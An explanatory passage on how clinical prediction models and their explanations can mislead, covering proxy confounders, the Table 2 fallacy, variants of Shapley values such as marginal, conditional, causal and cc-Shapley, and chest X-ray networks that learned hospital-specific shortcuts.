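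Such examples are built to make a point, but *cc-Shapley* also drew 3,000 linear causal models at random, each with eight features. When a second feature acted mainly as a collider, including it usually moved the first feature's coefficient well away from its value when that feature was used alone. These random models are not a sample of medical problems, but they show that the distortion can arise in models that were not designed to produce it.

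### Insulin ranks first

Diabetes is a confounder because it damages the kidneys and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin. The records omit diabetes, so the model uses insulin as a proxy for it. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 10,000 have diabetes and half of them take insulin. Of those with diabetes, 30% have kidney disease, whether or not they take insulin. None of the other 9,000 people take insulin, and 5% of them have kidney disease. Kidney disease then affects 150 of the 500 people on insulin (30%) and 600 of the 9,500 who are not (about 6%).

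Carriero and colleagues warn that patients' health would probably get worse if someone concluded that insulin harms the kidneys and advised them to stop taking it.

Insulin is still a good predictor as long as doctors keep prescribing it the same way. But it is an incomplete substitute for diabetes, because the 500 people with diabetes who don't take insulin get an estimate of 6% when their risk is 30%. A developer who wondered why a treatment ranked highest might think of adding diabetes to the records, which would correct those estimates and reduce insulin's weight to zero. The explanation could therefore lead to a better model, provided the developer already knew that insulin treats diabetes.

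Developers sometimes deliberately use a treatment as a stand-in for a missing test. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation estimates the chance that someone with chronic kidney disease will need dialysis or a transplant within two or five years. It requires a urine test for the protein albumin, but Cleary, Prieto Merino and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a new albuminuria-free risk prediction equation for kidney failure*, found a recent result for only 23% of 116,158 patients in Stockholm. Guidelines recommend certain blood pressure drugs for kidney patients who have albumin in their urine, so Cleary and colleagues included a prescription for these drugs among their candidate features as a possible proxy for the test. It was one of the ten features selected.

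Among patients who had the urine test, the new equation ranked risk slightly less well than the old one, with a C statistic of 0.926 against 0.950. The C statistic is the counterpart of AUROC for outcomes that occur over time. As with vasopressors in intensive care, the weight on the prescription reflects both how ill the patients are and what the drug does for them.

### One regression, three causal questions

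A readable model of the same hospital would be misleading in the same ways. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for the mistake of reading every coefficient in a regression as the same kind of causal effect. The name refers to the second table in a typical medical paper, which lists the coefficients.

Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, gave the mistake its name and illustrated it with a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke over the next ten years. In their graph, age and smoking both affect the chance of infection and the chance of a stroke, and age also affects smoking. The researchers fit a logistic regression:

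log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

If the graph is complete and the regression has the right form, β₁ is the total effect of HIV infection, because holding age and smoking fixed removes the confounding. The smoking coefficient, β₂, is only a *direct effect*. The regression also holds HIV fixed, so β₂ leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. β₃ is narrower still, because it is the effect of growing older with both smoking and HIV status held fixed. Since the three coefficients measure different kinds of effect, comparing them does not show which factor matters most. DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a teaching page on causal graphs, points out that a direct effect can even have the opposite sign to the total effect.

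Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured variable *U*, perhaps childhood poverty, that affects both smoking and stroke. β₁ is still correct, because *U* is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the regression holds fixed. But β₂ now mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of *U*. β₃ is wrong too, although age and *U* are unrelated in the population. Smoking is a collider, affected by both age and *U*, so holding it fixed links them. The researchers can't solve this by dropping smoking from the regression, because they need it to estimate the effect of HIV.

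A regression adjusts every coefficient for the same set of other variables, but each causal question needs its own set. In the first graph, estimating the total effect of smoking requires a regression without HIV, and estimating the total effect of age requires one with age alone. Westreich and Greenland suggest fitting separate models, or printing only the coefficient for the main exposure and listing the other variables in a footnote. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, which illustrates the problem with data on almost three million Californian births, describes the fallacy as still common.

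In the stroke study, researchers at least chose the other variables to isolate the effect of HIV. But developers of a clinical prediction model usually choose features because they improve the estimates, so readers may not be able to safely interpret even one coefficient as an effect.

### Why plausible signs are a poor test

Doctors often judge a model's face validity by checking whether each feature moves the estimate in the direction they expect. In the simulated hospital, age would fail this check, although it is a true cause of the disease and the model correctly describes its association among hospital patients. Insulin would probably pass, because doctors know that people who take it often have kidney trouble, but it is the only one of the four features with no effect on the disease.

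The simulation shows that a well-performing model can mislead in these ways, but not how often real models do. Carriero and colleagues could explain each odd result because they had drawn the graph. They note that a real model may have hundreds of features and that doctors rarely have a complete graph of them.

The Kidney Failure Risk Equation has a surprising negative sign on its age term, although kidney function declines with age. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends the equation for deciding whom to refer to a specialist, and *An independent validation of the kidney failure risk equation* prints it. With the other features equal, being ten years older multiplies the predicted rate of kidney failure by 0.80. Tangri, Grams and colleagues (2016) tested the equation on 721,357 patients in 31 cohorts in *Multinational assessment of accuracy of equations for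 predicting risk of kidney failure*, and got 0.80 again when they refitted it to these cohorts. The original equation's C statistic was 0.90 at two years, so it ranked patients very well with a sign that a cautious reviewer might have rejected.

Older patients may be less likely to reach kidney failure because many of them die first. In *The Effect of Age on Performance of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation*, Hundemer, Tangri and colleagues (2021) followed 1,701 people with advanced kidney disease at a clinic in Ottawa. Within two years, 55% of those under 60 had started dialysis or received a transplant, and 3% had died first. Among those aged 80 or over, the figures were 26% and 34%.

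Death doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because leaving out everyone who died first still gives 57% for the younger group and 39% for the older one. Some older patients may decline dialysis, and the study would count them as free of kidney failure. Poor kidney function may also be a collider, since both ageing and disease cause it. Ageing reduces kidney function slowly and some diseases reduce it fast, so a 45-year-old with poor function is more likely than an 85-year-old to have a fast-moving disease. These explanations are guesses, and the published percentages can't distinguish between them.

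For patients aged 80 or over, the equation predicted an average two-year risk of 33%, but Hundemer and colleagues observed 26%. They attribute the overestimate to how the equation treats deaths. A reviewer who took the negative age term for an error and made it positive would have raised these predictions even further.

The opposite error is to trust a model because all its signs make sense. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three models that predicted deaths in an American hospital from only the diagnosis codes for each stay, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. These signs all make clinical sense, but the models are useless at the bedside because the hospital finalises the codes only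 after the patient has left or died.

The mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 92 studies that used two versions of the same public database to predict something about a patient's current stay. Of these, 37 (40%) used codes from that stay as features, which the database's documentation warns against.

One odd result was that a superficial injury to the cornea ranked as the 17th most important feature in Ramadan and colleagues' boosted-tree model. They suggest that staff record such a minor complaint mainly when a patient is stable, in which case the code reflects how much attention the staff could spare. This feature was a clue to how the hospital made its records, but nothing about the sensible features at the top of the list suggested a problem. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to catch this kind of fault by fixing the moment of prediction in advance and checking that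 each feature has been recorded by then.

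## One prediction, several sets of Shapley values

SHAP values split the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction into contributions from each of the patient's features. Researchers have proposed several ways of doing this, all of which use the same formula and are called Shapley values, but they can give different answers for the same patient and model. To interpret "insulin: +0.10", a doctor needs to know which version the developer used.

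### The Shapley formula

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to share a group's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. In a prediction model, the features are the players and the gap is the winnings. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, write the share of feature *i*, out of *n* features, as

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

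The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The quantity *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* are available. With no features it is the average prediction, and with all of them it is the patient's prediction. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* is added to *S*.

The first bracket is a weight. It equals the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* when we reveal the features one at a time in random order. A Shapley value is thus the average change in the prediction when we reveal feature *i*. With two features, each comes first in half of the orders, so both weights are ½. With 20 features, there are 524,288 sets for each feature, and many programs sample some of them instead of using them all.

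Shapley proved that only this formula has all four of these properties. The shares add up to the total. Two features that contribute equally to every set get equal shares. A feature that contributes nothing to any set gets zero. The shares for the sum of two games are the sums of the shares. But the proof takes *v* as given. In game theory, *v*(*S*) is what the players in *S* would win on their own. A prediction model needs a value for every feature, so the developer has to decide what to enter for the features outside *S*.

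### Three ways to leave a feature out

Suppose a model has two features, diabetes and insulin, and the developer wants its prediction for someone who has diabetes, leaving insulin out.

*Marginal* values fill the gap with the insulin entries of random patients, whether or not those patients have diabetes:

*v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*x*ₛ, *X*₋ₛ) ]

Here *x*ₛ stands for this patient's entries for the features in *S*, *X*₋ₛ for other patients' entries for the rest, and E for an average. *Conditional* values use only patients who match on the features in *S*, which here means people with diabetes:

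*v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ ]

*Causal* values use the entries that patients would have if someone set the features in *S* by intervention. Here that means giving everyone diabetes and letting doctors prescribe as usual:

*v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*X*) | do(*X*ₛ = *x*ₛ) ]

To compute this, the developer needs a causal graph of the features.

Marginal values are, confusingly, also called interventional. The name goes back to an argument by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. As Heskes and colleagues summarise it, the inputs of an algorithm differ from the features of the real world. Typing a new value into one column of a patient's record leaves the others unchanged, so an intervention on the inputs amounts to the marginal average. Heskes and colleagues drop this distinction and apply "do" to the patient rather than the record, so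 the patient's other features may change as well.

The software adds to the confusion. SHAP was originally defined using conditional values, but its general-purpose program, KernelSHAP, in practice produces marginal values because it fills in the missing features without regard to the ones it keeps (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*).

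### A worked example: diabetes and insulin

Half of a clinic's patients have diabetes, and exactly those patients take insulin. Diabetes damages the kidneys and insulin does not affect them. The true risk of kidney disease is

0.10 + 0.20 × diabetes

where diabetes is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest. The developer's program, which cannot tell the two columns apart, happens to fit this model instead:

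0.10 + 0.20 × insulin

The model gives every patient exactly the right risk. For a patient with diabetes who takes insulin, it predicts 0.30, and its average prediction is 0.20, so the Shapley values have to divide a gap of 0.10. The three versions start from these predictions:

| Features available | Marginal | Conditional | Causal, diabetes → insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
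| Diabetes only | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Insulin only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

They differ only in the second row. For marginal values, the developer enters diabetes and takes the insulin entry from random patients, half of whom don't use it, so the model's average prediction stays at 0.20. The formula then gives

- insulin: ½(0.30 − 0.20) + ½(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.10
- diabetes: ½(0.20 − 0.20) + ½(0.30 − 0.30) = 0

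For conditional values, the developer looks only at people with diabetes. They all take insulin, so the prediction is 0.30 as soon as either fact is available, and the other fact adds nothing:

- insulin: ½(0.30 − 0.20) + ½(0.30 − 0.30) = 0.05
- diabetes: ½(0.30 − 0.20) + ½(0.30 − 0.30) = 0.05

Causal Shapley values computed with the correct graph are also 0.05 each, for a different reason. Giving someone diabetes leads a doctor to prescribe insulin, and the insulin entry raises the prediction. Heskes and colleagues split each causal value into a direct and an indirect part. The value for diabetes is entirely indirect, while insulin's is entirely direct.

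None of these results matches the causes of kidney disease. If the developer knew the true risk function and computed its marginal Shapley values, diabetes would get 0.10 and insulin 0. Stopping the patient's insulin would leave the kidney risk at 0.30, but deleting insulin from the record would lower the model's prediction by 0.20. That drop is twice the model's marginal value for insulin because Shapley values measure from the average patient, and half of the clinic's patients take insulin.

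### Models that agree about every patient

A second developer fits a model to the same records, and the program happens to pick the diabetes column. The two models give every patient the same prediction, so no test on the clinic's patients could show that one is better. Yet the marginal values reverse, to 0.10 for diabetes and 0 for insulin. The causal values also change to 0.10 and 0, because giving someone insulin does not give them diabetes. The conditional values stay at 0.05 each, because they depend only on predictions for the kinds of patients who exist.

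The marginal values also depend on predictions for patients who do not exist. Let *a* be a model's prediction for someone with diabetes who does not take insulin, and *b* its prediction for someone on insulin without diabetes. For any model that is right about the clinic's real patients, the marginal value for diabetes works out at

0.05 + (*a* − *b*)/4

and insulin gets the rest of the 0.10. The records contain no such patients, so nothing in them constrains *a* or *b*. If both can be anything from 0 to 1, the value for diabetes can be anything from −0.20 to +0.30. Someone who wanted to hide a model's use of a feature could take advantage of this. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate illegally among real people but behave differently on the unrealistic combinations that KernelSHAP feeds in, so that the explanations look fair.

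In real records, two features rarely match perfectly, but a weaker form of the problem is common. Models can predict about equally well while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies one explanation method to models that make the same predictions and still finds that their SHAP values disagree. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity point to different genes, and connects the differences to the settings developers try during fitting. A laboratory that tested only the genes at the top of one model's list might therefore be testing genes that rank high only because of the settings chosen.

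Disagreement between attributions does not prove that the models work differently inside, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions. Some of the disagreement comes from the explanation program, which may rely on random sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that rerunning such a program on the same model can give substantially different explanations of one loan applicant's unfavourable prediction. Drawing more samples reduces this variation, but it would not help the two developers at the clinic, whose values are computed exactly, without sampling.

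### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on what someone wants to know. Marginal values are true to the model because they give zero to any feature the model does not use. Conditional values share credit among features that carry the same information, which makes them true to the data.

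Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model of death within five years, fitted to survey data on 25,535 Americans. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The marginal value of body mass index is therefore zero, but its conditional value is nonzero because it is correlated with waist circumference and the other features. A nonzero value for an unused feature would be a strange answer for someone who wanted to know how the model works. It could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using permitted features as substitutes for a forbidden one, though they add that simpler checks of correlation can also find substitutes.

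Their two main tests favour different versions of Shapley values. In the first, they fitted a model of loan default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their average one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking can include features that the model ignores, and changing those has no effect on the prediction. In the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 genes chosen at random. The model was a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values. The conditional ranking was therefore more useful for a laboratory deciding what to test next, but the simulation was favourable because all the causes were in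 the records and no gene was an effect of the drug response.

Chen and colleagues also spread the credit in the gene test another way, by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that distributes weight over correlated features. The developer can then use marginal values without relying on only one gene from each group.

Kumar and colleagues are less willing to recommend each version for a different purpose. They call the choice between marginal and conditional values a catch-22. Marginal values involve running the model on combinations of features unlike any in its data, where its output may be meaningless. Conditional values require estimates of how every set of features relates to the others, and they also depend on how many columns contain the same information. Suppose the clinic adds a column for blood sugar test strips, which all patients with diabetes and no others receive.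 Although no prediction has changed, the conditional value for diabetes drops from 0.05 to 0.033, and the two treatment columns together now get twice as much credit as the disease.

They also doubt that Shapley values show people how to change the model's output. In one of their examples, the score is 2 − (*x* − 1)² and averages 0. When *x* = 1, its Shapley value is +2, but any change to *x* would lower the score.

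Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, think both slogans are overstated. Suppose a model of heart disease just adds a cholesterol measure to a blood sugar measure. Cholesterol averages 0.5 in the population and blood sugar 1.5, and the patient has 0 for both. The marginal values are then −0.5 and −1.5. The model treats the two measures alike, but blood sugar gets three times the credit, only because the patient is further from the average on it. A clinic whose patients had different averages would get different values for the same person and the same model. Conditional values may not be "true to the data" either, because they still explain the model's output and so miss any relationship in the data that the model has missed.

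Ter-Minassian and colleagues want developers to choose the version of Shapley values that answers the clinical question. In one of their cases, a model recommends treatment by sex alone, in a population where men are more often eligible for surgery. The marginal value for eligibility is zero, which shows that the model ignores it. Conditional values give eligibility some of the credit because it is correlated with sex, so the model looks fairer than it is. But a marginal value of zero for sex would not prove that a model is fair. In a clinic with only male patients, sex gets a value of zero even if the model would refuse surgery to all women.

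### A high value for something that is not a cause

The leukaemia test might suggest that features with high Shapley values are at least likely to be causes. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, give a counterexample with perfectly measured data. Three independent causes, *A*, *B* and *C*, produce an outcome *T*, and they also produce a second variable, *S*:

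*T* = *A* + *B* + *C* + noise

*S* = *A* + *B* + *C* + separate noise

*T* could be a disease and *S* a symptom. The same three exposures cause both, and neither causes the other. Ma and Tourani divide up the accuracy of the whole model instead of one patient's prediction, so the formula's value for a set of features, *v*(*S*), becomes the proportion of the variation in *T* that a regression on those features explains. The symptom gets a Shapley value of 0.255, and each true cause gets 0.165.

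The symptom ranks highest because it summarises all three causes. On its own, it explains 56% of the variation, compared with 25% for any one cause. But when the model includes all three causes, removing the symptom leaves the explained variation unchanged at 75%, whereas removing one of the causes lowers it to 62.5%. Preventing the symptom would also not prevent any cases of the disease.

Ma and Tourani show that the separate terms in the Shapley formula hold more causal information than their sum. If the estimates are ideal and no effects happen to cancel out, a feature that adds nothing to even one set of other features is neither a direct cause nor a direct effect of the outcome. The symptom adds nothing to the set of three causes, so by this test it is neither. The published ranking obscures this because it averages that zero with the symptom's larger contributions to other sets.

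### Adding causal knowledge

Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values give no credit to root causes, such as a genetic marker, that act only through other features. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and does not use the season. A day at 13°C gets the same marginal explanation in autumn as in winter, although 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Causal values give the season a share of the credit because the season affects the temperature.

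These values still divide the model's prediction among its features. The graph shows how the features affect one another, but not whether they affect the patient's outcome. The causal values for the first model would be 0.05 each even if insulin did damage the kidneys, as long as the model and the arrow from diabetes to insulin stayed the same. Taking "causal" to mean that insulin adds five percentage points to the patient's kidney risk is the same mistake people make with ordinary SHAP values.

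*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds the outcome to the graph. The method learns the graph from the data with a series of statistical tests, estimates how strongly each feature affects the outcome, and multiplies each feature's attribution by its share of the total effect. It then rescales the results so that they add up to the gap again. In one simulation, smoking and stress cause lung cancer and also make people drink coffee. Standard KernelSHAP gives coffee an attribution of 1.95, whereas Causal SHAP gives it zero.

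The result is correct about lung cancer, but it can hide what a model does. With the correct graph, the method would give diabetes 0.10 and insulin 0 for the clinic's first model, which uses only the insulin column. A developer looking for faults would not learn from these values that the model depends on a prescription. The developer could not learn the correct graph from the clinic's records either, because diabetes and insulin never differ in them. The method also assumes that there are no hidden variables, so it does not apply to cases like the simulated kidney hospital, where the records omitted diabetes.

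Ng and colleagues had no known causes to check against in real data, so they added features to a model in order of importance and measured how well it predicted. For bowel disease, Causal SHAP's AUROC was 0.8594 and the next best method's was 0.8589, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Even a large difference would not have shown that the features were causes, because this test measures only how well they predict.

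Another approach, do-Shapley, replaces the model's prediction with the outcome, so that *v*(*S*) = E[*Y* | do(*X*ₛ = *x*ₛ)]. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) argues that both marginal and conditional values misrepresent the data-generating process because they ignore its causal structure. In the clinic, do-Shapley correctly gives diabetes 0.10 and insulin 0. But insulin gets 0 because the graph has no arrow from insulin to kidney disease, and a doctor might have hoped to learn from the explanation whether insulin causes the disease.

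*cc-Shapley* also explains the outcome, but treats the feature under study differently from the others. It intervenes on the other features and merely observes this one:

E[*Y* | *X*ⱼ, do(*S*)] − E[*Y* | do(*S*)]

*cc-Shapley* is meant to remove collider bias. Its main example is the meal before a diabetes test. Blood sugar is 85 + 0.4 × grams of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise, and 15% of patients have diabetes. For a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 99% if the patient ate 20 grams of carbohydrate, 21% after 60 grams, and under 0.1% after 100 grams. Breakfast is what psychologists call a suppressor, a feature that helps prediction by accounting for irrelevant variation in another feature. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective, and according to *cc-Shapley*, so do the causal values of Heskes and colleagues.

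With cc-Shapley values, breakfast gets zero, because breakfast alone carries no information about diabetes, and neither does a blood sugar reading that someone has set. Blood sugar keeps a positive value even though it is a sign of diabetes and not a cause, which is useful to a doctor making a diagnosis. By contrast, do-Shapley assigns zero to any feature that is only an effect of the disease.

The method does not remove confounding, however. Applying its definition to the clinic gives diabetes 0.10 and insulin 0.05, because people on insulin do have more kidney disease. These two values add up to 0.15, more than the gap of 0.10, so cc-Shapley values cannot serve as a division of the prediction. The results for the clinic's first model, all with the correct graph where a graph is necessary, are:

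| Version | What it explains | Diabetes | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The model's use of its columns | 0 | 0.10 |
| Conditional | The model's predictions for groups of real patients | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Causal | The model's prediction after changes to the patient | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Causal SHAP | The model's prediction, reweighted by effects on the outcome | 0.10 | 0 |
| do-Shapley | The outcome after interventions on the features | 0.10 | 0 |
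| cc-Shapley | The outcome's association with each feature, without collider bias | 0.10 | 0.05 |

### If the assumed graph is wrong

Suppose the developer mistakenly draws the arrow from insulin to diabetes. Giving someone diabetes would then have no effect on their insulin entry, and the causal values for the first model would change from 0.05 each to 0.10 for insulin and 0 for diabetes. A graph in which some third factor causes both would give the same values. Heskes and colleagues present four graphs that all fit the same data but lead to different causal values. The developer cannot detect the mistake from the records, and the explanation looks as authoritative with the wrong graph as with the right one. Ter-Minassian and colleagues warn that such methods may "force" explanations to fit the assumed causes. They recommend causal versions for justifying clinical decisions, but not where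 doctors know too little to draw the graph.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) tests how errors in the arrows affect a related method, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference case to the case under study. It corrupts 25%, 50% or 75% of the arrows in simulated data and in a network of genes. Removing or reversing true arrows made the attributions worse, while adding false arrows did little harm. This makes sense if the method estimates each arrow's strength from data, because it can then give a false arrow a strength near zero but cannot estimate the strength of a missing one. The result suggests that developers who are unsure whether an arrow exists should include it, but they still need to know its direction.

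That advice doesn't apply to every method. Asymmetric Shapley values, which reveal causes before their effects, can change when someone adds an arrow of zero strength. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model whose prediction depends on whether two features differ. Each feature gets ¼ until the developer declares that one comes before the other, and then the earlier one gets 0 and the later one ½. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), which also uses an ordering of the features, calls the graph "a modeling input rather than an observed ground truth" and alters its arrows to see how much the attributions change. Developers of clinical models could likewise compute attributions under each graph that their doctors consider plausible. If insulin gets 0.10 under one graph and 0.05 under another, the report should give both.

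### Saying which version was used

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that publish attributions. Researchers would state, among other things, the model and the output they are explaining, the reference population, how they handled missing features, how much sampling error remains, and which known problems apply. Without the rule for missing features, a published Shapley value is "an underdetermined quantity". For the clinic's first model, the essentials are that the values are marginal and measured against all patients, half of whom take insulin, and that diabetes and insulin are identical in the records. Stating these would warn a reader that the zero for diabetes reflects the choice between two identical columns.

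The checklist is a proposal that no standards body has adopted. It lists mistaking attributions for causal effects among known problems, but the sample report for a credit model mentions only that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated. In a clinical report, the authors should also state whether they interpret any of the values as causal effects and, if they do, include the causal graph.

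*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes cards for the person who receives the explanation. Its sample card for a doctor covers the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's own. For each feature, it plots their SHAP values with a band showing how much the model's prediction changes when only that feature varies. If the band is wide, the doctor should not use the plot to judge, for example, what the model would predict for an older patient. The provider would have to state which conclusions are safe. The paper suggests that cards could help meet the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their professional users to interpret the output. Under the amended timetable, this requirement applies to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from August 2028.

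The clinic's first model would get the best possible rating on a card of this kind. The model is a simple sum, so the band around the insulin plot would have no width. The card's designers assume a doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction, and they describe reading SHAP values as facts about the real world as a separate mistake. A doctor wondering whether to change the prescription would most need a warning on the card that the plot does not show what insulin does to the kidneys.

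## Chest X-ray models that used the wrong signals

To find out whether a model relies on a signal that will fail when hospitals use it, a developer can change the input, refit the model or test it on patients from elsewhere. These checks do not require knowledge of causes in the body, such as what insulin does to the kidneys. Chest X-rays have supplied some of the clearest examples of such signals, because a network that reads images receives every pixel, including those that show a hospital's equipment and labels.

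### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested whether neural networks that read X-rays worked at hospitals that had not supplied their training images, which no earlier study they knew of had done. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional neural networks, which combine small local patterns in an image into larger ones, to recognise pneumonia.

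A network fitted to NIH images had an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai. A network fitted to Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 on new images from there and 0.717 on NIH images. A network fitted to both hospitals' images seemed much better, with an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals together, but it scored 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Most of the apparent improvement came from telling the hospitals apart. The pooled network had an AUROC of 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, about the same as the separate networks. However, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia and NIH supplied 80% of those without. AUROC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without, and in 73% of these pairs the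 image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A rule that ignores the content of the images and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scores 0.861.

Zech and colleagues next trained a network to identify the hospital from the image. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output, highlighted the metal token that technicians place beside a patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

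This result shows that the information was in the images, but not that the pneumonia network used it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of large reusable image models, warns against equating the presence of information with its use. To test whether the network used the information, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals differed.

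| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the network performed better on the original hospitals' images and worse on Indiana's. This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect on performance. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The experiment also does not prove that pooling data is a mistake. The original pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, while the networks fitted to one hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756. But it would have been wrong to expect the pooled network to match the 0.931 it scored on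 the original hospitals' images.

A network developed for a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network identified, without error, whether portable-scanner images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

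### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, several groups published networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington suspected that the networks had learned something else. They trained networks on data assembled in the same way as in the published papers (Allen School, 2021).

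In those data, the images with COVID-19 came from one source and the images without it from another. Janizek calls this worst-case confounding. A network can get every answer right by recognising the source, without learning anything about the disease. Statistical correction cannot fix this, because neither source has patients both with and without COVID-19 to compare. A difference in dates can cause a similar problem. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) describes a comparison of 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients with 1,069 of patients who had other kinds of pneumonia before COVID-19 existed. A network could tell the two groups apart by any change in equipment or practice between the two periods.

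The networks that DeGrave and his colleagues trained did well on held-back images from the original sources, but their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. The team used heatmaps and image-generating networks to find out what influenced the predictions. The heatmaps highlighted left and right markers, image corners and the diaphragm, sometimes along with the lungs and sometimes instead of them. The team had expected a data set from a single region to be safer, but networks trained on it showed a similar drop in accuracy.

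DeGrave thought that hospitals rarely or never used such networks in clinical care, since they diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. But at least one network, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.

### Why debugging needs no causal claim about disease

Developers can criticize the network's reliance on the metal token without knowing what causes pneumonia. The criticism rests on two claims. The first is that the network's output depends on the token, which developers can test by covering or moving it. The second is that the token's association with pneumonia will be different at another hospital, which they can test with images from there. A targeted test could prove either claim wrong, which Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* is necessary for an explanation to be useful for debugging.

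A signal can be useful for diagnosis without causing the disease. A network that used only causes would have to ignore the white patches that radiologists look for in a pneumonia patient's lungs, which are effects of the infection. Those patches are good signals because the infection produces them in any hospital, whereas the link between a metal token and pneumonia depends on who sent images to the researchers.

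Deciding which associations will last requires knowing how hospitals work, and sometimes how they treat patients. DeGrave gives the example of a network that infers from an X-ray that a patient is old and raises its estimate of the probability of COVID-19 accordingly. The association with age may be real, but a doctor who reads the output as a finding in the lungs and then also adjusts for the patient's age will count age twice.

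Each test also has limits. A fall in accuracy at another hospital might come from sicker patients or different labelling instead of a shortcut. Mount Sinai's X-rays, for instance, were labelled as pneumonia whenever the radiologist's report raised it as a possibility. A test at another hospital also won't reveal a shortcut that exists in every hospital. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by putting a drain in the chest. Zech and colleagues warned that a network might learn to detect the drain, perform well at every hospital, and miss the untreated patients in an emergency department who most need a diagnosis. Developers can check for this by testing images with and without drains separately.

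### Shortcuts in newer models

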